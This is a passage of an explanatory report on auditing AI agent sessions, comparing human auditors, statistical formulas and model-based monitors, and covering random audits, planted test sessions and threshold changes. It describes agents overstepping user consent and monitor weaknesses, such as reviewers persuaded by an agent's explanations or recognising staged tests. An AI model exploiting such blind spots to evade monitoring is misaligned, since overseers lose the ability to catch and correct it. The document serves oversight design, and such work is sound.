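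A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It used just three weighted criteria, including whether the officer had seen a suspicious object, and the police could have used it to recover most of the weapons with 8% of the stops. The rule still depends on an officer seeing the object, but it consistently weights that observation heavily and gives no weight to many of the other reasons for a stop.

This is good evidence that officers weighed their suspicions badly, but it doesn't show that a formula could find armed people in a crowd, because the model only ranked people whom officers had already stopped. Officers also filled in the forms after the stops, and Goel and colleagues note evidence that officers used stock phrases to justify them. If so, the recorded reasons may differ from what the officers noticed.

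Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented in the stops least likely to find a weapon, partly because many lived in areas where officers used lower thresholds for stopping people. Even after adjusting for location, Goel and colleagues found that stopped Black and Hispanic people were less likely to have a weapon than white people stopped in similar situations, which suggests discrimination.

### Suspicion at the airport

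A points system can't make up for observations that carry little information. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent behaviour detection officers to airports across the country to look for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers had less than 30 seconds to observe the average passenger. Each sign carried points, and the total could trigger escalation in two stages. Passengers who passed the first threshold had their belongings searched and were interviewed informally. If they passed the second, officers called in the police.

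The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little support for using behavioural signs to identify suspicious airport passengers. By 2013, a US screening programme based on such signs had cost about $900 million. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on reviews covering more than 400 studies of deception, in which people told truth from lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of those reviews found no difference between people with training in fields such as law enforcement and people without it. Of 25 behaviour detection officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective.

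Suppose an auditor at the company with 100,000 sessions a day judged each session by the agent's tone, and correctly classified 54% of harmful sessions and 54% of harmless ones. The auditor would flag 27 of the 50 sessions that warrant an audit and about 46,000 that don't.

The government had run its own test at 43 airports, comparing 23,265 passengers whom officers chose by the points system with 71,589 chosen at random. The points system found more people with forged documents and similar problems. But GAO considered the result inconclusive, because the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. The government also added airports partway through, so differences between seasons and airports could have distorted the comparison.

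GAO also describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Officers there seemed to do better than chance at choosing passengers who needed further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared those passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the apparent success was due more to profiling than to reading behaviour.

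GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the TSA's revised list. Those signs may still work, but the finding shows that an organisation can run a suspicion programme for ten years without learning whether most of its signs do.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody saw

A judge setting bail has far more information than an airport officer and more time to use it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied about 758,000 cases in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, under state law. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

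A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the data contained no outcome for anyone a judge had detained. The judges might also have had good reasons for detaining them that the records don't show. A company has the same problem with sessions it never audits.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The two groups of 100 should be similar because the court assigned cases more or less at random. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes they know, and use the model's risk predictions to remove the ten riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss their court dates than the strict judge's 80, the model's predictions were a better basis for detention than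 the strict judge's decisions.

The model's selections were better than the judges'. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, with some further assumptions, that using the model could cut missed appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances. The judges made mistakes in clear cases as well as borderline ones. They released almost half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

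The judges had also seen the defendants in person, which gave them information the model lacked. Yet a second model, which predicted what the judges would usually do, also outperformed their actual decisions. One plausible reason is that its predictions left out influences that varied from day to day, including reactions to a defendant's manner in court. But the judges may also have considered outcomes that the researchers' measure of success left out, such as whether a defendant would lose a job.

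The lenient-and-strict comparison would work for audits too. If the company assigns flagged sessions to auditors at random and one auditor opens twice as many as another, a formula can choose half of the sessions that the first auditor opened. The company can then compare what the first auditor found in that half with what the second auditor found.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction, because the injury will keep him at home. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

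An auditor sometimes knows relevant facts that don't appear in the record of past sessions. Suppose an agent emails the monthly sales figures to the usual manager, and the monitor gives the session a low suspicion score of 1. The auditor knows that the manager left for a competitor yesterday. The score would have been just as low however many ordinary sessions the monitor had for comparison.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that when experts are free to depart from a formula, their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. A real broken leg is specific and checkable, and it nearly decides the matter. A vague feeling that something is wrong with a session may be a reason to look for such a fact, but a company that lets the feeling override scores will probably lose accuracy.

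The case for human judgement is stronger when the score itself is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decided whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores without the staff knowing. The researchers later worked out the correct scores.

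The staff did follow the scores to some extent, since their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool. But they were less likely to follow a score that was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a family's score didn't seem to fit that information.

The study shows that people can catch a broken score, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better than a working one. The same sort of fault could easily occur when monitoring AI agents. If an update stopped the monitoring software from counting payments, every invoice agent would suddenly look inactive, and an auditor who opened one session full of payments would know that something had gone wrong.

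### Why reviewers miss rare cases

People looking for something they seldom find become worse at finding it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task that resembles screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of this may come from haste. People who have just pressed "no" a hundred times may press it again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect disappeared in their task when people could take back their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. Neither experiment involved reading a long record, so the size of the effect in session audits is unknown.

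Auditors are affected by how rare real cases are in their queue, not by how rare they are in all traffic. The strict trigger's precision is 23%, so about one in four of the sessions it flags is a real case. For the sensitive trigger, the figure is one in 26. In a random sample of sessions it is one in 2,000, and most auditors would go for weeks without seeing a real case. A precise trigger saves time and may also keep reviewers alert.

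One remedy is to add cases with a known answer to the queue. In further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, reduced the misses. Ten planted sessions a day would use 5% of the company's 200 daily audits. They would also let the company estimate how often its auditors miss a real case, which it can't easily do otherwise.

Too many alerts have a similar effect. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those overrides were correct because the warnings were false. But doctors who get used to overriding false warnings may also dismiss true ones, a danger Axelsson anticipated for security officers.

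Reviewers can also defer to an automated system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly.

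The hotline staff in Pennsylvania resisted wrong scores better than the radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, possibly because the staff had information the score didn't include, while the radiologists and the supposed AI were looking at the same image. If so, an auditor who reads only the session that the monitor read will tend to agree with the monitor, and is better placed to disagree if they can also check the user's permissions and the network logs and make phone calls.

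A company can reduce auditors' deference to the score by hiding it until they have recorded a view. If every session in the queue was flagged, this works only partly, because being in the queue already suggests guilt. Mixing in some unflagged sessions would help.

### What users approve

The most common human judgement of an agent's actions comes from its own user, who has to approve a request before the agent acts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

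A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they review plans more carefully. But a user can reject a plan because it is a poor way to build the software, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

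| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised detection from 89% to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. One might expect a second reviewer with independent judgement to add more.

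The experiment has limits that favour the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. They judged one request in the middle of other work, unlike an auditor who spends an hour on a case. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate for this test. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though the 0.4% false alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test on real tool calls makes it unlikely that this explains the result.

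Anthropic's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and the comparison leaves out sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

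The classifier does much worse when the danger is less obvious. In its earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in running computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit files within its project without a check. The 81% is therefore the miss rate for auto mode as a whole, not for the classifier alone. Scenarios designed to be ambiguous are also harder than ordinary work.

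In these tests, the classifier was better than inattentive approvers at catching obvious dangers. None of the tests compared it with a careful audit, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

### The model reviewer as a third kind of judge

Research on statistical formulas and human judgement can't simply be applied to an AI model that reads a session and gives a verdict. Such a model reads requests in ordinary language and considers the context, as a person would, but it can do so 100,000 times a day.

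A formula has fixed weights, which people can inspect and fit to past outcomes. A model reviewer has no fixed rule for weighing evidence, and a small change in its instructions can change the result. Its scores need calibrating before anyone can treat them as probabilities. A good argument can also persuade a model reviewer, as it can a person but not a formula. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads. When the company tried leaving in both the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier got worse at recognising agents that had overstepped.

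A version of the classifier with even more of its input removed, leaving only the agent's actions, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The classifier needs the user's messages to identify what the user wanted.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a question the user could have answered in a few seconds. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

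A model reviewer doesn't tire over a long session as a person does. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, whereas 200 human auditors differ in background. Adding more copies can average out random variation without correcting errors that all the copies share. Those errors can involve users as well as agents, for instance if the model rates the same request as more suspicious in one dialect than in another.

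The company can get some of the benefits of a formula by asking the model specific questions about each session, such as whether the agent met a refusal or whether the user named the recipient. It could then weight the answers using a statistical model fitted to past audits.

### Agreement between reviewers

If two auditors disagree about the same session, at least one of them is wrong, so it makes sense to check how well they agree before trusting either. But the percentage of sessions on which they agree is almost useless when suspicious sessions are rare. If two auditors each flag 100 of the company's 100,000 sessions and have no flags in common, they still agree on 99.8% of the sessions, because neither flagged the other 99,800.

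Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Jarmak gives an example with 100 items, of which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree about 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but because each grader passes 90%, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.44. If both graders pass everything, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

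*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how well people agree when they judge agent behaviour. Human annotators read records of several AI agents working together and sorted their failures into types. They labelled the same records independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the process on new records. By the end, the annotators' agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88. An AI model using the same definitions reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

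The company would probably see lower agreement than this. The annotators had worked out the definitions together, and the failures were mostly botched tasks, such as an agent ignoring its instructions or stopping too early. It is easier to agree that an agent stopped too early than that it exceeded its permission. Still, the process is worth copying, because if a company's auditors can't agree on what "warrants deeper audit" means, a formula fitted to their findings will reproduce their inconsistency.

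Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are correct. A model that always agrees with human reviewers will repeat their mistakes, and reviewers who all defer to the same score can agree without any of them having examined the case. Testing for correctness requires cases with a known answer, and a random sample contains too few defective ones. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2% of items have a defect, so a sample of 100 contains two, and missing one of them cuts the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Testers can solve this by including extra defective items and correcting for their number afterwards.

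### A division of labour

On this evidence, the company should have people choose the signals, software check for them, and a formula weigh them. For example, an auditor who has seen an agent retry after a refusal can suggest that sequence as a signal. Software or a model reviewer can then check every session for it, and the company can use audit results to set its weight. If the company has few audit results, it can start with a short list of signals and rough weights, as in the New York rule.

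People should investigate flagged cases because they can find facts the monitor didn't have. Kale and colleagues (2025) provide some direct support for this in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, where sending people only the cases a monitor had already flagged improved detection by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. People should also decide what happens to the user, since suspending an account requires a judgement about fairness and consequences, which suspicion scores don't include.

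Auditors should be able to overrule a score, but they should have to name the fact that justifies it. The company can then check whether overrides of each kind were right. If auditors keep clearing sessions because the supplier confirmed the new account, it may be worth having the software look for that confirmation and include it in the score.

Users should get few questions, and those should be about things only they know, such as "Did you mean to delete the shared copy as well?" They should not have to answer "Allow this command?" dozens of times a day. Auto mode partly achieves this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

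The company should still reserve a few audits for hunches. For example, auditors could use 10 of the 200 daily audits on any sessions that bother them, whatever their scores. Over a month of 20 working days, that makes 200 audits chosen this way, enough to see whether experienced people notice things that the monitor misses.

### An experiment with equal budgets

None of the studies above tests this arrangement on agent misconduct. A company could do so by mixing 120 staged sessions, in which an agent does something that warrants an audit, with 12,000 real ones. It could then compare four methods that each choose 240 sessions to audit: auditors working without scores, a formula, a model reviewer, and a combination in which the formula chooses 220 sessions and auditors choose the other 20. A separate panel would audit every chosen session without knowing which method chose it. This would require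 at most 960 audits, or about five days of work for the company's reviewers.

Every method selects from the same sessions, which avoids the shifting mix of airports and seasons in the TSA's test. The blind panel avoids that test's other main flaw. The staged sessions have known outcomes whether or not anyone selects them, so the experiment avoids the bail study's missing-data problem. About six of the real sessions will probably also warrant an audit, and some may go unnoticed, but that is too few to change the result much.

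A model reviewer may recognise staged cases as artificial by their style. Confirmed past cases would be more realistic, but the company's existing monitor found most of them, so using them would favour any method that resembles that monitor. It would be safer to use both kinds and report the results separately.

The number of staged sessions also matters. Suppose the formula finds 30 sessions that the auditors miss, and the auditors find 12 that the formula misses. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 1% of the time. With 40 staged sessions and the same proportions, the counts would be 10 and 4, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

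An equal budget should also include the time spent choosing which sessions to audit. If auditors skim each of the 12,120 sessions for one minute, they will spend 202 hours before the first audit. If a full audit takes an hour, that leaves time for only 38 of the 240 audits. People could be better judges than the formula and still find fewer cases. The company should report the results with skimming time included, to show which method to use, and also without it, to show whether people or the formula have the better judgement.

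The combined method would test the value of hunches. If the auditors' 20 choices uncover more than the sessions the formula ranked 221st to 240th, the auditors are noticing something that isn't in the formula, and they should choose a larger share of the sessions to audit. The next step would be to ask them what they noticed.

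## Random audits and learning from what audits find

In an experiment with staged sessions, the company knows which sessions warranted an audit. In daily operation it knows this only about sessions that somebody has audited, and the trigger chooses most of those. The two-stage cascade in the running example flags 138 sessions a day, and reviewers find that 38 of them warranted an audit. Reviewers can't tell from these audits whether the cascade missed 12 other cases that day or 1,200.

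### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the known outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. In the bail study, only the defendants whom judges released had labels.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company on whether software could judge applications. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that the loan officers had approved. There were no records to check when the officers had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made.

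A company considering a new trigger has similarly one-sided evidence. Suppose the new trigger would flag 100 of the 138 sessions that the old one flagged in a day, plus 40 that the old one let through. Past audits found 30 real cases among the 100. The other 40 sessions were not audited and could include anywhere from none to 40 real cases, so the new trigger would find between 30 and 70 a day. The old trigger finds 38, so past audits can't settle which is better. But unlike the lender, the company still has the 40 sessions on record and can audit them.

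The company could also assign each session to one of the two triggers at random. Both halves of the traffic should then contain about the same number of real cases, so if one trigger finds 60 more than the other, it also misses about 60 fewer. D'Amour uses the same reasoning to explain a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about human decisions made with and without AI advice. Over 20 days, the old trigger might find 380 cases in its half and the new one 440. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The company would then know which trigger misses fewer cases, but not how many either one misses.

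### How retraining creates a loop

Selective labels do more damage if the company uses audit findings to retrain the monitor. If it labels every unaudited session harmless, the 12 missed cases a day add about 360 mislabelled examples a month to the training data, and the retrained monitor will tend to score similar sessions even lower. Leaving unaudited sessions out of the training data avoids this mistake, but then the monitor learns only from the kinds of session it already flags.

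In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac studied a loop of this kind in police records. In Oakland, California, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although survey data suggested drug use was fairly even across the city. When Lum and Isaac ran a crime-prediction algorithm from the company PredPol on these records, it mostly picked the same neighbourhoods for extra patrols. They then assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they fed those extra records back in, the algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most of the crime was in the places it had already picked.

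PredPol replied that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That defence is reasonable for crimes such as car theft, which victims report wherever the police patrol. Victims will also report some agent misconduct, such as a failure to pay a supplier, but nobody may ever notice other misconduct, such as an agent reading a payroll folder.

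*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a very small difference between areas is enough to start the feedback loop. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with odds that depend on the crimes recorded in each so far. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Counting crimes that residents report as well weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

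The same thing can happen with audits. Suppose a company has more flags than it can check and splits 200 audits a week between invoice agents and research agents. Real cases make up 20% of the invoice agents' flagged sessions and 30% of the research agents'. The company starts with an equal split, then divides each week's audits in proportion to the real cases found in each group the week before.

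| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of invoice agents | 100 | 80 | 62 | 46 | 33 | 23 |
| Audits of research agents | 100 | 120 | 138 | 154 | 167 | 177 |
| Cases found, invoice agents | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Cases found, research agents | 30 | 36 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 53 |

By week 6, the research agents account for 11 times as many findings as the invoice agents, although their flags are only one and a half times as likely to be real. Moving the audits raises the weekly total from 50 cases to 58, but it also gives the company a badly distorted picture of how the two groups compare and would make it slow to notice a change. If misconduct among the invoice agents doubled, their findings would rise from 5 to about 9, which the company could easily mistake for chance.

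Dividing the findings by the number of audits corrects this. In week 6 it gives about 20% and 30%, the correct rates. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the system drops 90% of the records from that area and 10% of those from the other. In simulations with Oakland data, the uncorrected model sent all patrols to the area with the most recorded crime, while the corrected one settled near that area's true share of 57%. The correction assumes that officers search equally hard everywhere. If auditors look harder at research agents because of their reputation, dividing by the number of audits won't correct for the extra scrutiny.

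*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels. One reason is that a correction can only give more weight to cases that somebody examined, so it can't account for a kind of session that the company never audits.

### What 62 random audits a day can find

A random audit gives every session some chance of getting a label. After auditing the day's 138 flagged sessions, the company's reviewers can audit 62 more, which they could pick at random from the 99,862 unflagged ones. Twelve of those unflagged sessions warrant an audit, so the reviewers would find one about every 134 days.

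This is far too slow to measure the detection rate. If a month of random audits found nothing, the company could be 95% confident only that the cascade misses no more than about 160 cases a day. After a year, it would have done about 22,600 random audits and found perhaps three cases. It could then estimate that the cascade misses between 3 and 39 cases a day, which means a detection rate between 50% and 93%.

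Random audits are much better at revealing a large failure. If an update gave the agents a bad habit that appeared in 1% of sessions and the cascade missed all of it, 62 random audits a day would have a 96% chance of finding at least one example within five days. Random audits can find such a habit even if nobody anticipated it.

One discovery can also lead to others. Suppose a random audit finds an agent forwarding customer files to a contractor's private address. The company can search its stored sessions for messages to that address, then for similar messages to other addresses, and may find dozens of cases in an afternoon.

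### Random audits at the tax authority

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run random audits since 2001. It groups tax returns by income and claimed tax credits, picks returns at random within each group, and has examiners check them almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a scoring system that helps select returns for ordinary audits. The IRS doesn't train that system on the findings of ordinary audits, which removes the main way the system's own selections could feed back into its training.

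The programme's sample has shrunk. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and 3,400 for 2016. The IRS attributes this to declining resources and expects the sample to stay at about 4,000. Critics also object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong.

Random audits tend to cover small groups poorly. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the programme's first round included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw conclusions about them. Yet in December 2025, IRS officials told GAO that the programme's data had low coverage of incomes over $5 million. A company that audits agent sessions at random would have the same difficulty with an unusual type of agent that runs only 20 sessions a day.

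An audit can also miss problems. The examiners' findings imply that individuals underreported their taxes by $145 billion a year in 2014 to 2016, but the IRS raises this to $278 billion to allow for what examiners didn't find. It calculates the adjustment by comparing examiners who checked the same kinds of income and estimating what the best of them would have found on every return. The adjusted figure may still be too low if all examiners miss the same things. In a pilot with returns showing more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different problems than regular examiners did.

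Because a session's record doesn't change, the company can audit the same session twice to check the adjustment, which the IRS can't do with a taxpayer. Suppose two auditors independently examine the same 100 sessions. One finds 24 real cases and the other finds 20, with 16 cases found by both. The first auditor found 16 of the second's 20, or 80%, which suggests that the first auditor's 24 cases are about 80% of the total, or about 30 cases in all. If the auditors tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

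Random audits also produce results slowly. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Its figures for tax year 2022 are largely a projection from those same audits, according to IRS notes on the release. They put the share of tax that people pay voluntarily and on time at about 85%, much as before, but the projection assumes that people's behaviour hasn't changed, so it can't show whether compliance has risen or fallen.

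### Sampling near the threshold

The company will find missed cases faster if it samples more heavily where they are likely to be. Suppose the 2,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores contain 6 of the 12 missed cases, and the other 97,862 contain the remaining 6. If reviewers use 50 of their spare audits on the top 2,000 and 12 on the rest, they will find a missed case about once a week instead of once every 134 days.

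These audits come from an uneven sample, so the company has to weight the results. Inverse probability weighting counts each finding as one divided by the session's chance of being selected:

estimated cases = sum of 1 / *p* over all audited sessions that turn out to be real cases,

where *p* is that chance. A session in the top 2,000 has a 1 in 40 chance, so each case found there stands for 40. In the rest, each stands for about 8,200. Flagged sessions are certain to get an audit and count once. The estimate is correct on average, however unevenly the company samples, as long as every session has some chance of selection and the company knows what it is.

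An estimate that is correct on average can still be useless in any particular month. In most 20-day periods, reviewers would find about three cases in the top group and none in the rest, so the company would estimate 6 missed cases a day. But in about one period in 68, they would find a case in the rest, which would raise the estimate by about 400 a day.

Sampling near the threshold also rarely finds missed cases with very low scores, like the unfamiliar attacks that an earlier cascade confidently labelled harmless. If all 12 missed cases were of this kind, the 12 audits outside the top group would find one about every 680 days, less often than even sampling would.

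### Combining random and targeted tax audits

Henderson and colleagues tested this trade-off on IRS data. They took returns from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, whose outcomes were already known, and simulated an agency that saw results only for the returns it selected. Each year the agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. It had to recover as much unpaid tax as possible and estimate the average amount taxpayers owed.

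One method always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another chose some returns that way and the rest at random. A third, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns by predicted underpayment, sampled more heavily from the higher groups, and chose at random within each group, so every return had a known chance of selection.

| Method of selection | Source of the estimate | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
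| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random sample | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions and some random | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions and some random | Random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins | Inverse weights | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

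Every method except purely random selection recovered about the same amount, given the uncertainty in the figures, but the methods differed in how well they let the agency estimate the total. Always choosing the highest predictions gave a steady estimate that was wrong by about a sixth, while adaptive bins gave one that was right on average but varied a lot between simulations.

Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because public agencies often need estimates that are provably unbiased. A private company may not need such proof. When bias and spread are combined into one typical error, adaptive bins miss by about 25%, while the model's estimate after some random selection misses by only about 10%. However, that estimate's bias won't average out over the years, and the company has no guarantee that the bias will stay small.

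The results are encouraging for targeted sampling in general, but nearly half of the random tax audits found something to correct, while only about one in 8,300 of the company's unflagged sessions contains anything to correct. Any method that learns from random findings will work much less well on those sessions.

### Cheap review of a larger sample

Random sampling works better if software does most of the reading. OpenAI does this when it sends 5% of the traffic its probes didn't flag to a more expensive monitor. Suppose the company has an AI model read 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions a day, which contain 0.6 missed cases on average. If the model catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, people will check about 50 sessions a day and find a missed case about every two days.

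The 80% is the doubtful number, because all of these cases got past two monitors and monitors often miss the same things. If the model catches only 20% of them, it finds one about every eight days. If the company still assumed 80%, it would also underestimate the number of missed cases by a factor of four. A model from another developer might have different blind spots, but giving the model evidence that the first monitors lacked, such as network logs, should help more. People should also audit a few of the sessions that the model clears, although the odds of finding anything there are even lower.

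### Planted test cases

The company can measure detection directly by planting sessions that it knows should be flagged. The planted cases in the previous section went into the auditors' queue to test the auditors. Cases that test the trigger have to enter the traffic before any monitor scores it. Planting ten a day gives 200 in 20 days. If the cascade flags 152 of them, its detection rate on planted cases is 76%, give or take about 6 points. Random audits couldn't produce such a precise figure even in years. Planting also adds little audit work, because nobody has to audit a planted session that the cascade misses.

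A detection rate measured on staged misconduct applies only to the kinds of misconduct someone thought to stage. The rate will look too high if the staged cases are cruder than real ones, or if the monitor recognises them by their style. Past cases that came to light through customers' complaints are good models for staging, because the company didn't depend on its own trigger to find them.

A payment in a staged session must not move real money. The company also has to remove staged sessions before it counts misconduct or retrains the monitor. Otherwise, retraining would teach the monitor to recognise the company's tests.

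The company can combine these methods within its 200 audits. The cascade flags 138 sessions, and reviewers will also receive about 8 planted sessions a day. Auditors choose ten more on a hunch. If a model reads 3,000 unflagged sessions, it will flag about 30 for people to check. That leaves 14 audits for sessions picked at random, which is enough to reveal, within about three weeks, a failure that affects 1% of traffic.

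### What to log

The company can revise its threshold sensibly only if it records what happened to sessions that scored below it. For every session, flagged or not, it should log the score from each stage, the version of each monitor, the threshold in force and the session's chance of selection for audit. For audited sessions, it should also log the reason for the audit, the auditor, the finding and the fact that decided the case.

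For the invoice agent, the entry might read "score 7, threshold 6, flagged, audit certain, harmless, supplier confirmed the new account by phone". An ordinary session's entry might read "score 2, threshold 6, not flagged, 0.01% chance of audit, not audited". Unflagged sessions need entries too, because without them nobody can work out how many sessions a threshold of 5 would have flagged. Each audit's entry also needs to give the reason for the audit, because sessions picked on a hunch had no known chance of selection and have to stay out of the weighted estimate.

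*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that would travel with each agent and state its rules, including which events to log, how long to keep them and how often to review the rules. A software check rejects the file if the company would delete records before the next review. This is useful because a company that reviews its threshold every 90 days but deletes sessions after 30 can't reopen most of the cases it needs. To protect users' privacy, the company might keep all the scores for a year but the full text only until the next review.

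### Changing the threshold

The company should recheck the threshold on a fixed schedule, after any change to the monitors or agents, and when the number of flags or the detection rate changes more than chance would explain. With an average of 138 flags a day, daily counts from about 115 to 161 are ordinary variation, and real traffic will vary somewhat more. A fall in the detection of planted cases from 76% to 60% over a month should also prompt a check. A single missed case found by a random audit usually isn't a reason to change the threshold. It is better to look for a signal that would have revealed the case, because lowering the threshold far enough to catch one low-scoring session could flag thousands of others.

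Before a new threshold takes effect, the company can apply it to current traffic without acting on the result. Reviewers then audit a random sample of the sessions that only one of the two thresholds, old or new, flags. Changing the threshold and the monitor in the same week would make it hard to tell which change caused any difference.

The person who changes the threshold shouldn't be someone whose work gets easier when there are fewer flags. That rules out the head of the review team acting alone, as well as the managers of the agents under review. A reasonable arrangement lets the person on duty lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but requires a second signature from outside both teams before anyone raises it. Mavračić's format has a place for such sign-offs and requires every exception to a rule to have a named approver, a reason and an end date.

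Each change also needs a written explanation that a successor could follow. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting key components of the AI models it had begun using to select returns for its random audits, and warned that the agency could lose knowledge of those components.

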